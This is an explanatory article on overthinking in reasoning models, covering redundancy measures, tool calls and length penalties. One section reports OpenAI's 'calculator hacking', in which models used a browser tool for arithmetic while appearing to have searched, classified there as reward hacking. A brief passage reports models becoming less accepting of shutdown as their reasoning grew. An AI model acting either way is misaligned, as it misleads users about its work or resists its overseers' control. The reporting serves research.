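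Telling a model to make fewer tool calls works badly. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models without special instructions made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Prompts that discouraged calls reduced them on both easy and hard tasks, and accuracy fell more per call avoided on the hard tasks. Asking the models to reason before acting removed some unnecessary calls, but also many necessary ones. One Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it was going to make but never made a valid one.

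Part of the difficulty, according to *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026), is that models' judgments of whether they need a tool often don't match whether it would help. Small predictors that took the models' internal activations as input made better decisions about when to call a tool, and using them improved performance for most of the open models tested. The activations evidently contain information about when a tool is useful that the models don't fully use when deciding whether to call one.

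### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

The experiments so far took place in research settings, mostly with small models. OpenAI has described a related problem in ChatGPT, which it calls "calculator hacking". Starting with GPT-5.1, its models sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. A user could easily think the model had looked up the result when it had only done arithmetic.

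OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. Neither that post nor the accompanying research paper identifies the reward that produced it. The behaviour resembles the empty code blocks in DeepEyesV2, since in both cases the model makes a call that doesn't do what it appears to do. That resemblance isn't evidence that OpenAI gave a bonus for tool calls.

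*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives rates for two later models. The researchers removed identifying information from real conversations, then had another model grade the replies.

| | Calculator hacking per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, measured | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, measured | 35.2 |

The rate for GPT-5.4 is about one turn in 2,800. That is rare for any one user, but more than three times the rate for GPT-5.2. The rate for GPT-5.1 was higher still, and was the highest for any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked across these models. The figures exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API, so rates there could differ.

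To make the forecast, Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They finalized the prediction after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results from real use. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they studied. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

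The researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment and compared the results with the model's real behavior. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked for, and that with a perfect simulation no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it. Tools remain a harder problem for such forecasts because tool results depend on websites and files that change between the original conversation and the test.

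## Overthinking when only the final answer is rewarded

Models also overthink when the reward doesn't depend on length, steps or tool calls. Chen, Xu and colleagues named this behavior in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024). One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, contained 13 solutions to the same problem. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 usually solved a problem two to four times within a response and tended to produce more solutions on easier tests.

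A second solution can be a useful check, so counting solutions doesn't show how much of the text was wasted. Zhai and colleagues tried to measure the waste directly by cutting responses short and seeing whether the model could still answer.

### How much of a correct response is needed

Zhai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 60 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model answered every problem three times, giving 2,520 responses. They analysed only the 1,880 correct ones.

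A program split each chain of thought into steps, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "wait" and "therefore". It then kept only the first step, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, and had the model give a final answer. It repeated this with the first two steps, the first three and so on. If a response has N steps and the forced answer is first right after step k, then

redundancy = 1 − k/N.

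If a 20-step response's forced answer is first correct after step 4, the last 16 steps are redundant, or 80% of the response. For responses of more than 30 steps, the program tested about 30 evenly spaced cutoff points.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the measurement with an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the problem and the partial reasoning and gave its own answer. The table shows average redundancy in percent. Level 5 is the hardest level in MATH-500.

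| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, outside judge | Level 5, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 58 | 69 | 58 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 60 | 91 | 60 | 85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68 | 34 | 61 | 52 | 46 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91 | 34 | 91 | 31 | 83 |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct responses needed only their first step. Harder problems needed more reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on Level 1 problems and 19 on Level 5 problems, but its responses also got longer, so redundancy fell by only 13 points.

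Some of the waste is visible in the responses. When asked for the domain of log x², which is every number except zero, DeepSeek-R1 found the answer in its first step. It then took 85 more steps, in which it derived the answer again and considered which base the logarithm had and other ways to read the question. By contrast, it needed all 45 of its steps on a problem about converting between number bases.

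### Known answers and lucky guesses

If the model answers correctly after step k, the measure treats this as proof that the later steps were unnecessary. But the model may have been able to answer correctly before it wrote anything. The first cut comes after step 1, so the measure doesn't include a comparison with a model that doesn't reason at all. Both tests are public and years older than the models, so it is more likely that some of the answers were in the models' training data.

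Many easy questions don't need written reasoning. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-32B got 96% of the easy questions right without its thinking phase. If a model can do the same on GSM8K, its redundancy there will be close to the maximum whatever it writes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tracked whether errors in a chain of thought carried through to the answer. Among late errors with three or four steps left, 38.1% carried through on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 4.8% on GSM8K. The final answer on GSM8K evidently depended much less on what the model had just written.

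One of Zhai and colleagues' own examples shows the problem. DeepSeek-R1 took 141 steps to count the ways of seating people around a table, and the measure puts redundancy at 99% because one step was enough to get the right answer. But that step only set up the calculation, so the number must have come from memory or from computation that the model didn't write down.

When Qwen3 judged its own reasoning on MATH-500, it could do without 91% of the steps, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 31% of the same steps. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style. Another possible explanation is that the opening steps didn't contain the answer and Qwen3 supplied it. Even GPT-4o-mini's figure may be too high, since it could presumably solve many of these problems unaided.

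Lucky guesses also raise the measured redundancy, because the program stops at the first right answer and doesn't require later cuts to agree. If each forced guess had a 5% chance of being right and the guesses were independent, at least one of 30 cuts would give a right answer 79% of the time. The true effect is smaller because guesses from overlapping text are far from independent. Keeping a fixed share of each response's opening steps avoids this bias. When Zhai and colleagues did this, accuracy reached 75% to 85% only once they kept at least the first half. Cutting every response in half would therefore lose roughly one right answer in five.

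Another problem is that the measure excludes wrong responses. In some of these, the model may have found the right answer and then abandoned it, which would be the most harmful form of overthinking. In others, it may have stopped too soon.

A stricter approach is to find where the right answer first appears in the text. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find that step and reports that it typically came in the first third to half of the reasoning. By that measure, at least half of a typical chain of thought comes after the answer. This is probably a better estimate of how much text a model could skip, though it still treats every check after the answer as redundant.

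Stopping a model once it has reached the right answer also requires a way to detect that answer without looking it up, which the experimenters could do. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. The rule cut the word count by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before finishing the calculation.

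### The theorem about outcome rewards

Zhai and colleagues explain the redundancy with their theorem that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal when the reward depends only on the outcome, but the theorem is false as stated.

In one model of reasoning, a problem requires K successful steps. At each point, the policy can attempt to make progress, write an idle step that achieves nothing, or stop. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. The reward is 1 if at least K attempts have succeeded by the time the policy stops, and 0 otherwise.

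A policy that keeps trying to make progress until its K-th success and then stops always earns the full reward, so no policy can earn more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs K/p attempts on average, which is finite. For example, it needs six on average when K = 3 and p = 0.5.

The proof mistakenly treats the number of successes as unrelated to the decision to stop. Suppose K = 1, p = 0.5 and a policy that stops only after a success has stopped after four attempts. The proof gives a chance of (1 − p)⁴, or one in 16, that all four failed, but the chance is actually zero. The proof can't rule out such a policy, because it lets policies base their actions on earlier results, and the improved policy it constructs has to use the number of successes so far.

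The conclusion would hold for a model that couldn't tell whether any attempt had succeeded. It would have to choose the number of attempts in advance, and one more would always help a little. But with K = 1 and p = 0.5, the chance of failure is below 0.1% after ten attempts, so further attempts would add almost nothing.

An outcome reward doesn't discourage overthinking, although it doesn't make overthinking the best behaviour either. A policy that stops at the K-th success earns exactly the same reward as one that adds 1,000 idle steps before stopping.

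Real models fall between these cases, because they have some idea of whether they are finished but can't be sure. Let q be the chance that a model's current answer is right, f the chance that another check fixes a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The check changes the expected reward by

(1 − q)f − qs.

Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right, and a check fixes one error in five without spoiling any right answers. Checking then adds 0.01 to the expected reward, so an outcome reward favours it however many tokens it takes. With the penalty of 0.00003 per token used in the earlier example, a 500-token check would be penalized 0.015, which is more than it gains. If the check also changes 2% of right answers to wrong ones, it lowers the expected reward by 0.009 even without a token penalty. An outcome reward can therefore favour checks that a user would find wasteful,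 but it still discourages checks that introduce more errors than they fix.

### How training can increase checking

Training may affect how much unnecessary text a model writes even when the reward ignores that text. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only right answers and the correct format. They found the first sentence where a program could extract the right answer, then counted words associated with checking before and after it.

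As accuracy improved, the model checked its work more often both before and after reaching the answer. The extra checking beforehand may have helped it find the answer, but the increase afterwards suggests that it was also learning to continue when it didn't need to.

Wei and colleagues trace overthinking to GRPO's use of a single advantage for the whole response. Among responses to the same question, successful ones repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones, so training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning that found the answer.

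For example, suppose four of eight responses are right, and three of the right responses but only one of the wrong ones end with an extra check. With rewards of 1 and 0, each right response has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. Training then reinforces the extra check in three responses and discourages it in one, so checks become more likely even if none of them changed an answer. If checks were equally common in right and wrong responses, these effects would cancel.

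The word counts have a weakness, since a longer response has more room for every kind of word. Wei and colleagues found stronger evidence by altering the training. They took successful responses, removed the thinking after a point where the model could already finish correctly, and gave the shortened versions a higher score. After this training, three finished Qwen3 models used 22% to 28% fewer thinking tokens, and their average accuracy on five tests stayed within one point of its starting value. On the competition problems that Wei and colleagues examined closely, most of the reduction was in thinking after the answer had appeared.

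Ordinary GRPO shortened these three models' thinking by 2% to 9%. They had already learned to reason at length, so their thinking may have had little room to grow. GRPO's averaging rule, which may have caused some of R1-Zero's growth, could also have contributed to the lengthening in the first experiment.

### Why long responses are often wrong

A model's long responses use more computing time, and many studies find that they are also less accurate. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's MATH-500 responses by length into ten equal groups and calculated the percentage accuracy of each group.

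| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 93 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 93 | 73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84 | 91 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 84 |

These figures can't show that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers. If a model answers easy problems in 1,000 tokens with 95% accuracy and hard ones in 5,000 with 40% accuracy, its short responses will be much more accurate than its long ones even if it needed every token on the hard problems.

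The length limit may also explain part of the drop. Zhai and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words of prose, and mathematics usually takes more tokens per word. The longest responses from DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill averaged more than 4,500 words, so some were probably cut off before giving an answer. The longest from QwQ and Qwen3 averaged over 7,000 words, which suggests that the cap didn't apply to them in the same way. These two models' accuracy also held up best.

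Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* by comparing responses to the same question. Ten models each answered 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions 16 times. For each response, the researchers subtracted the question's average length from the response's length and the question's average accuracy from the response's score, then correlated the two differences. For most models, shorter responses to a question still tended to be more accurate, particularly on harder mathematics.

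*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies this finding by generating several responses at once, stopping when the first three finish, and taking their most common answer. This method beat an ordinary vote among all the responses at every compute budget tested.

Length could still be a symptom of mistakes rather than a cause of them. When a model takes a wrong turn, its response gets longer as it tries to recover, and is also more likely to end in a wrong answer. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found this pattern in tasks with a known number of required steps. Correct responses got longer as tasks required more steps, but wrong responses were even longer, largely because the model kept returning to mistaken or unstable hypotheses.

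Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by mapping each response as a graph and measuring the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. That share predicted accuracy more reliably than length did. On a 2025 mathematics competition, choosing the response with the smallest share out of 64 raised accuracy by up to 10%. When they removed the abandoned lines from wrong responses, the models reached the right answer substantially more often. The abandoned lines themselves were therefore lowering accuracy, apparently because a model doesn't fully discard an idea when it backtracks.

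In most of the models, the more accurate responses to a question contained proportionally less review of earlier work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy. Wei and colleagues found more repeated answers in successful responses, but repetition is a different measure from review, since a model can restate a settled answer several times without reconsidering its reasoning.

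The opposite failure is underthinking, which means stopping, or dropping a line of reasoning, before the problem is solved. According to *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 switched approaches more often and used more tokens in wrong responses than in correct ones. Such responses are too long overall, but shortening them alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the model explores each idea too briefly.

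How much length matters also seems to depend on the question's difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* grouped questions by how often Qwen3 models got them right. On questions with success rates between 25% and 75%, accuracy was highest near the average length of a right answer and fell for shorter and longer answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. This is partly a result of the grouping, because accuracy can't vary much on questions that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

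### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

The most direct way to test whether reasoning length has a causal effect is to vary it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this by asking models for different amounts of reasoning. They also sampled five responses to each question without specifying a length and compared the shortest with the longest.

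On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer, so the researchers designed or selected tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to go wrong.

| Task | More reasoning requested | Longer responses, no length requested |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Claude Opus 4 fell similarly; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
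| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved | Claude Opus 4 fell less; DeepSeek R1 was stable |
| Predicting students' grades, no examples | Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse; other models varied | Mostly flat or unclear |
| Predicting students' grades, with examples | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |
| Logic puzzles with many clues | Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini improved overall; many others were unclear | Most models got worse |

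The counting questions are trivial. One states that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, the models almost always gave the right answer, 2. With more reasoning, Claude models tried to use the irrelevant information. Some questions resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, but ended by asking only how many rooms there were. Models recognized the puzzle and often tried to solve it instead of answering the question.

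In the grades task, the number of hours a student studied was the best predictor. Without examples of real students and their grades, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning got longer, and its predictions got worse. Providing examples largely corrected this.

The two methods need separate columns because they gave different results on the logic puzzles. When models chose how much to reason, their longest responses were less accurate, but asking for more reasoning didn't generally reduce accuracy and sometimes increased it. Much of the drop in the first case may therefore come from models writing more when they are already struggling. In the counting task, asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning did lower its accuracy, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

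Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Extra reasoning also seems to help little with recalling facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can even reduce performance on such tasks. This is unsurprising when a model doesn't know a fact and can't look it up.

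### Overthinking in agents

An agent can often get information by acting, such as by running a program to see whether it works. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore define overthinking in agents as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. They studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score about 3,900 attempts for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10.

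The scorer looked for three patterns in an agent's behavior: continuing to plan without acting, taking several dependent actions without waiting for results, and ending the task after only imagining that the solution worked. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

That correlation has the same weakness as the one between length and accuracy, since a weak model may both overthink and fail. The score also counts giving up early as overthinking, which is close to measuring failure. Comparing attempts by the same model is a better test. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of problems at its low reasoning setting, for a total of $400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800.

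Using more tokens didn't mean more overthinking in this sense. At its high setting, o1 solved 29.1% of problems and scored slightly lower for overthinking than at its low setting (2.4 compared with 2.8). The extra reasoning was useful, but it was expensive at $1,400.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) varied the instructions while keeping the tasks the same. Asking six open models to develop several approaches and choose the best multiplied their reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% under ordinary instructions. Because the tasks left almost no room for improvement, the results show that extra exploration is wasteful on easy tasks but provide little evidence about hard ones.

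Runs with the most redundant checking had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none, and were no more successful. Checking probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since the more expensive runs made only two and a half times as many tool calls. The study used two programs to operate the agent, and one cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as the other on matched tasks. It sent a much longer fixed prompt and ran far more tests.

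Telling an agent to stop early had its own risk. When a task's description was ambiguous, agents told to stop early failed three out of five runs because they didn't read a file containing the requirements, while agents with ordinary instructions failed none.

### Hard tasks that need longer reasoning

More reasoning helped on hard work in several cases, including one in which o1's score rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. Weinberger and Hozez also tested higher effort settings on difficult software problems. The extra effort improved success for some combinations of model and task but only raised the cost for others.

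Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with questions about videos of rooms. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, they report that GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% at high reasoning effort and 67.3% at its default setting. The largest gain was in diagnosing faults in household devices, where the score rose from 57.0% to 68.8%. On inferring the layout of a room, it fell slightly, from 83.0% to 81.1%. Beyond a moderate amount of reasoning, gains levelled off and models tended to drift away from what the video showed.

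Some models can't make good use of extra reasoning. In the same study, the reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 57.9%, while the version without reasoning scored 60.7%. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), an agent using the small model Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of practical, multi-step tasks. No model in that comparison solved more than about 12% of the tasks.

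Without its thinking phase, Qwen3-32B answered 96% of the easy questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* correctly but only 15% of the hard ones. A reward that simply favoured short responses could therefore shorten responses to easy questions considerably, but also remove reasoning that hard questions need.

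## Charging for tokens: length penalties and what they cost

The obvious way to reduce overthinking is to penalize length, which is what the term −cL does in the equation from the opening section. Like a length bonus, this penalty is an input-based signal. It depends on the token count, which doesn't show whether a step is necessary for the answer or just a redundant check. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by leaving out necessary work, just as it can collect a length bonus by adding filler.

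Unlike a bonus, a length penalty discourages something the developer pays for. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, note that the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones grows with the square of a response's length, and that memory use grows linearly with length. If two responses are equally accurate, the shorter one is better. But it is hard to set a penalty that removes wasted tokens without also removing the reasoning.

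### Four ways to charge for length

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe the penalty that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for its reasoning model. It compares each response with the others to the same question. If Lmin and Lmax are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group, including the wrong ones, a response of length L gets

λ = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin).

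The length reward is λ for a right answer and the lower of λ and zero for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no bonus for being short but still loses reward for being long. The training program multiplies the length reward by an adjustable weight and adds it to the ordinary reward.

Suppose a model gives right answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their length rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the group also includes a wrong answer of 500 tokens, Lmin, the shortest length in the group, falls to 500, and the right answers' rewards become 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. The wrong answer gets zero, but including it lowers the 1,000-token answer's reward by 0.2.

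If a right answer earns 1 and the weight is 1, the four responses score 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.675. The 3,000-token response is right, but its advantage is −0.175, so training makes it less likely. Any weight below about 0.59 would keep its advantage positive in this group.

Because only relative length matters, a small difference in length can have a large effect. If two right answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens are the shortest and longest in their group, they get 0.5 and −0.5, the same as answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens would.

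Arora and Zanette discount right answers and leave wrong ones alone. Their reward is

R = 1 − α × σ((L − m) / s) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A right answer of average length loses α/2, and no right answer can lose more than α.

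Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add an instruction to think for n tokens to each question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 during training, and use the reward

R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − L|.

The resulting model is L1-Exact. For a second model, L1-Max, n is an upper limit. A correct answer then gets a reward of α(n − L) + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

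The fourth design, from *DAPO*, has no effect on most responses. Before any length penalty, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily to −1 at the generation limit of 20,480, so a response halfway between, at 18,432 tokens, loses 0.5.

The table applies each reward to the same four responses. It assumes that α = 0.2 for the discount, that the L1 models are asked for 2,000 tokens, and that L1-Max uses the same 0.0003 per token as L1-Exact.

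| | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 2,000 tokens | Right, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5, weight of 1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discount on right answers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| L1-Exact | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| L1-Max | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Penalty near the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the discount, the group's average is again 0.675, but the 3,000-token answer now has an advantage of about +0.17. Training still reinforces it, but less strongly than the shorter answers.

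L1-Exact penalizes each token above the requested length and rewards each token up to it. If a model could answer in 1,000 tokens and the user asks for 3,000, each of the next 2,000 tokens adds 0.0003 to the reward, more than the 0.0002 in the Netflix project's final scheme. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model to the requested length even when fewer tokens would be enough.

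The designs also differ on questions the model never solves. Under the Kimi formula, wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get 0, 0 and −0.5, so training discourages the longest attempt. If the solution needs 5,000 tokens, that is the wrong direction, and the likely result is underthinking. The discount gives all three zero, so the model learns nothing about length from them. (The cosine reward went the other way and favoured the longest failure.)

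### Savings and accuracy

Arora and Zanette applied their penalty to two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training took only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report these changes:

| Test | Reduction in tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% | 1.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 37% | 2.2 points |
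| AIME 2024 | 16% | 3.3 points |

On harder tests, token use fell by a smaller percentage and accuracy dropped more. With α at 0.2, the model used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 27% fewer on AIME, where its accuracy fell by about four points. One AIME question counts for 3.3 points, though each score averages ten attempts per question.

Some of this saving did not come from the penalty, since responses to MATH-500 and AIME got shorter even with α at zero. Arora and Zanette traced this to their training software, which divided the loss by response length, as GRPO does. When they removed the division, training with no penalty left length unchanged. Fatemi and colleagues had also shortened responses without a length penalty.

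The Kimi results show a larger loss. The full model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, and a short version scored 60.8% using an average of 3,272 tokens. Moonshot trained the short version with both the length penalty and a much lower token limit, so the penalty may not have caused the whole 17-point drop.

L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control, mostly because of AIME, where the uncontrolled model could write very long responses. L1-Max matched the uncontrolled model, often with as little as half the tokens L1-Exact used, because it could finish early on simple problems while L1-Exact used the same number of tokens on every problem. The uncontrolled model in both comparisons was trained with a 4,000-token limit. The original model, trained with a 24,000-token limit, still scored higher than L1, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect that L1 would need training with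 a longer limit to match it.

Training a model to work within a token budget worked much better than enforcing the budget from outside. An earlier method, S1, cuts a response off at the limit, or inserts the word "Wait" if the model starts to finish early. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, partly because S1 often stopped the model in the middle of its reasoning. L1-Max also did well against models that don't reason at length, averaging 47.8% on four mathematics tests with 816 tokens, compared with 45.6% with 840 tokens for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

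L1's headline figure overstates how precisely it controls length. On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the request, but responses that were too long offset those that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions, the average error was about 40%. The largest errors came at high token budgets, where the model had little use for the extra tokens.

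Adding the gradual length penalty in *DAPO* raised accuracy. Training originally counted any response that reached the length limit as a failure, so a sound solution could get the worst score only because it was long. Ignoring these responses raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a less noisy reward. The penalty doesn't affect most responses, so this result is weak evidence about penalties that affect every response.

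*Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* proposes three length rewards and reports much shorter responses in four settings, with the same or better performance. Shortening responses therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but in Arora and Zanette's experiments accuracy generally fell as responses got shorter.

### How a small penalty can have a large effect

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of a length penalty, as it does the size of a tool bonus, so Arora and Zanette found that α stops working as a control. Suppose every response to a question is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response then has an advantage of

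(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

and the longest has −1.73, whether α is 0.0004 or 0.4.

For comparison, when the penalty is small, a right answer has an advantage of about 1 on a question the model gets right half the time. Training therefore pushes harder for short answers on questions the model has mastered than for correct answers on questions it is still learning.

They tested this with a mild penalty, α = 0.05. Response length dropped quickly with the division, and accuracy fell sharply too, but the same penalty was safe without the division.

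### Penalties during early learning

A length penalty can also slow a model's progress while it is still learning to reason. Du and colleagues noticed this in preliminary experiments, so they trained without the penalty at first and added it later.

Arora and Zanette saw the same thing when they applied their reward to a base model with no reasoning training. The task was a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 53 from 32, 45, 76 and 54. The penalty slowed learning and lowered the best accuracy the model reached, but at equal accuracy the penalized model wrote less.

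| Accuracy during training | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 271 | 222 |
| 53% | 297 | 204 |
| 56% | 373 | 216 |
| 59% | 432 | 139 |

Trying many combinations helps in the game, and a model that doesn't yet know which ones are promising has to write them out. A length penalty lowers the reward for that search before the model has learned to search well. Arora and Zanette conclude that their method suits models that can already reason. Their experiment was a toy one, but the result agrees with Moonshot's experience on a much larger model.

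Even in a trained model, a penalty reduces the kinds of reasoning that help on hard problems. Arora and Zanette counted words and phrases that signal backtracking, checking and trying another approach in the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 responses. With α at 0.2, backtracking fell from 19.1 instances per response to 5.6, checks from 4.6 to 1.5, and new approaches from 6.3 to 1.4. Many of the lost checks were presumably redundant, since much of a typical response comes after the answer, but the counts can't show which ones.

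### The best length, and two ways to measure accuracy

If too little and too much reasoning both reduce accuracy, an intermediate penalty should work best. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* looked for it by training many versions of three small models with different types and strengths of penalty. In many of the comparisons, on both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

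The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalized version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. This is good evidence that a penalty can improve a model, although part of the gap may come from the training limit of 16,000 tokens, which a model averaging 12,000 would often reach. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one, so the benefit depends on the model.

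The study then distinguishes two measures that usually share a name. Single-sample accuracy is the chance that one response is right. Mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. One can rise while the other falls, as in this invented example of two models that each answer two questions ten times.

| | Question A | Question B | Single-sample accuracy | Mode accuracy |
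|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10 right | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 70% | 50% |
| Long reasoning | 6 right, 4 scattered | 6 right, 4 scattered | 60% | 100% |

The model with short reasoning gives consistent answers, even when they are wrong. The model with long reasoning makes more scattered errors, but its answers centre on the right one for both questions.

The trained models behaved similarly. As responses got longer, mode accuracy kept rising even where single-sample accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall. The share of responses that differed from the most common answer also rose at long lengths. With longer reasoning, the models could therefore solve more questions, but any one attempt was less reliable. In *When More Is Less*, Wu (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that errors build up from step to step, and finds that the best length depends on the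 task's difficulty and the model's ability.

The right penalty therefore depends on how the developer will use the model. If users see a single response, the best target is the length with the highest single-sample accuracy. If a program takes a vote among many responses, a weaker penalty may give better answers, because the vote discards stray errors. But a vote among ten responses of 12,000 tokens uses 120,000 tokens, about 18 times as many as one response of 6,600. Mode accuracy alone doesn't show whether the improvement is worth the extra tokens.

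### Shortcuts

A penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward, then tested it on other tasks. One was to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model had skimmed whole paragraphs and found nothing.

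With 100 attempts by each model, a gap of ten points is probably real. When instructed to work step by step, the model went back to the word-by-word method, so it still had the ability but had become less likely to use it. It also chose the shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty affects planning as well as wordiness.

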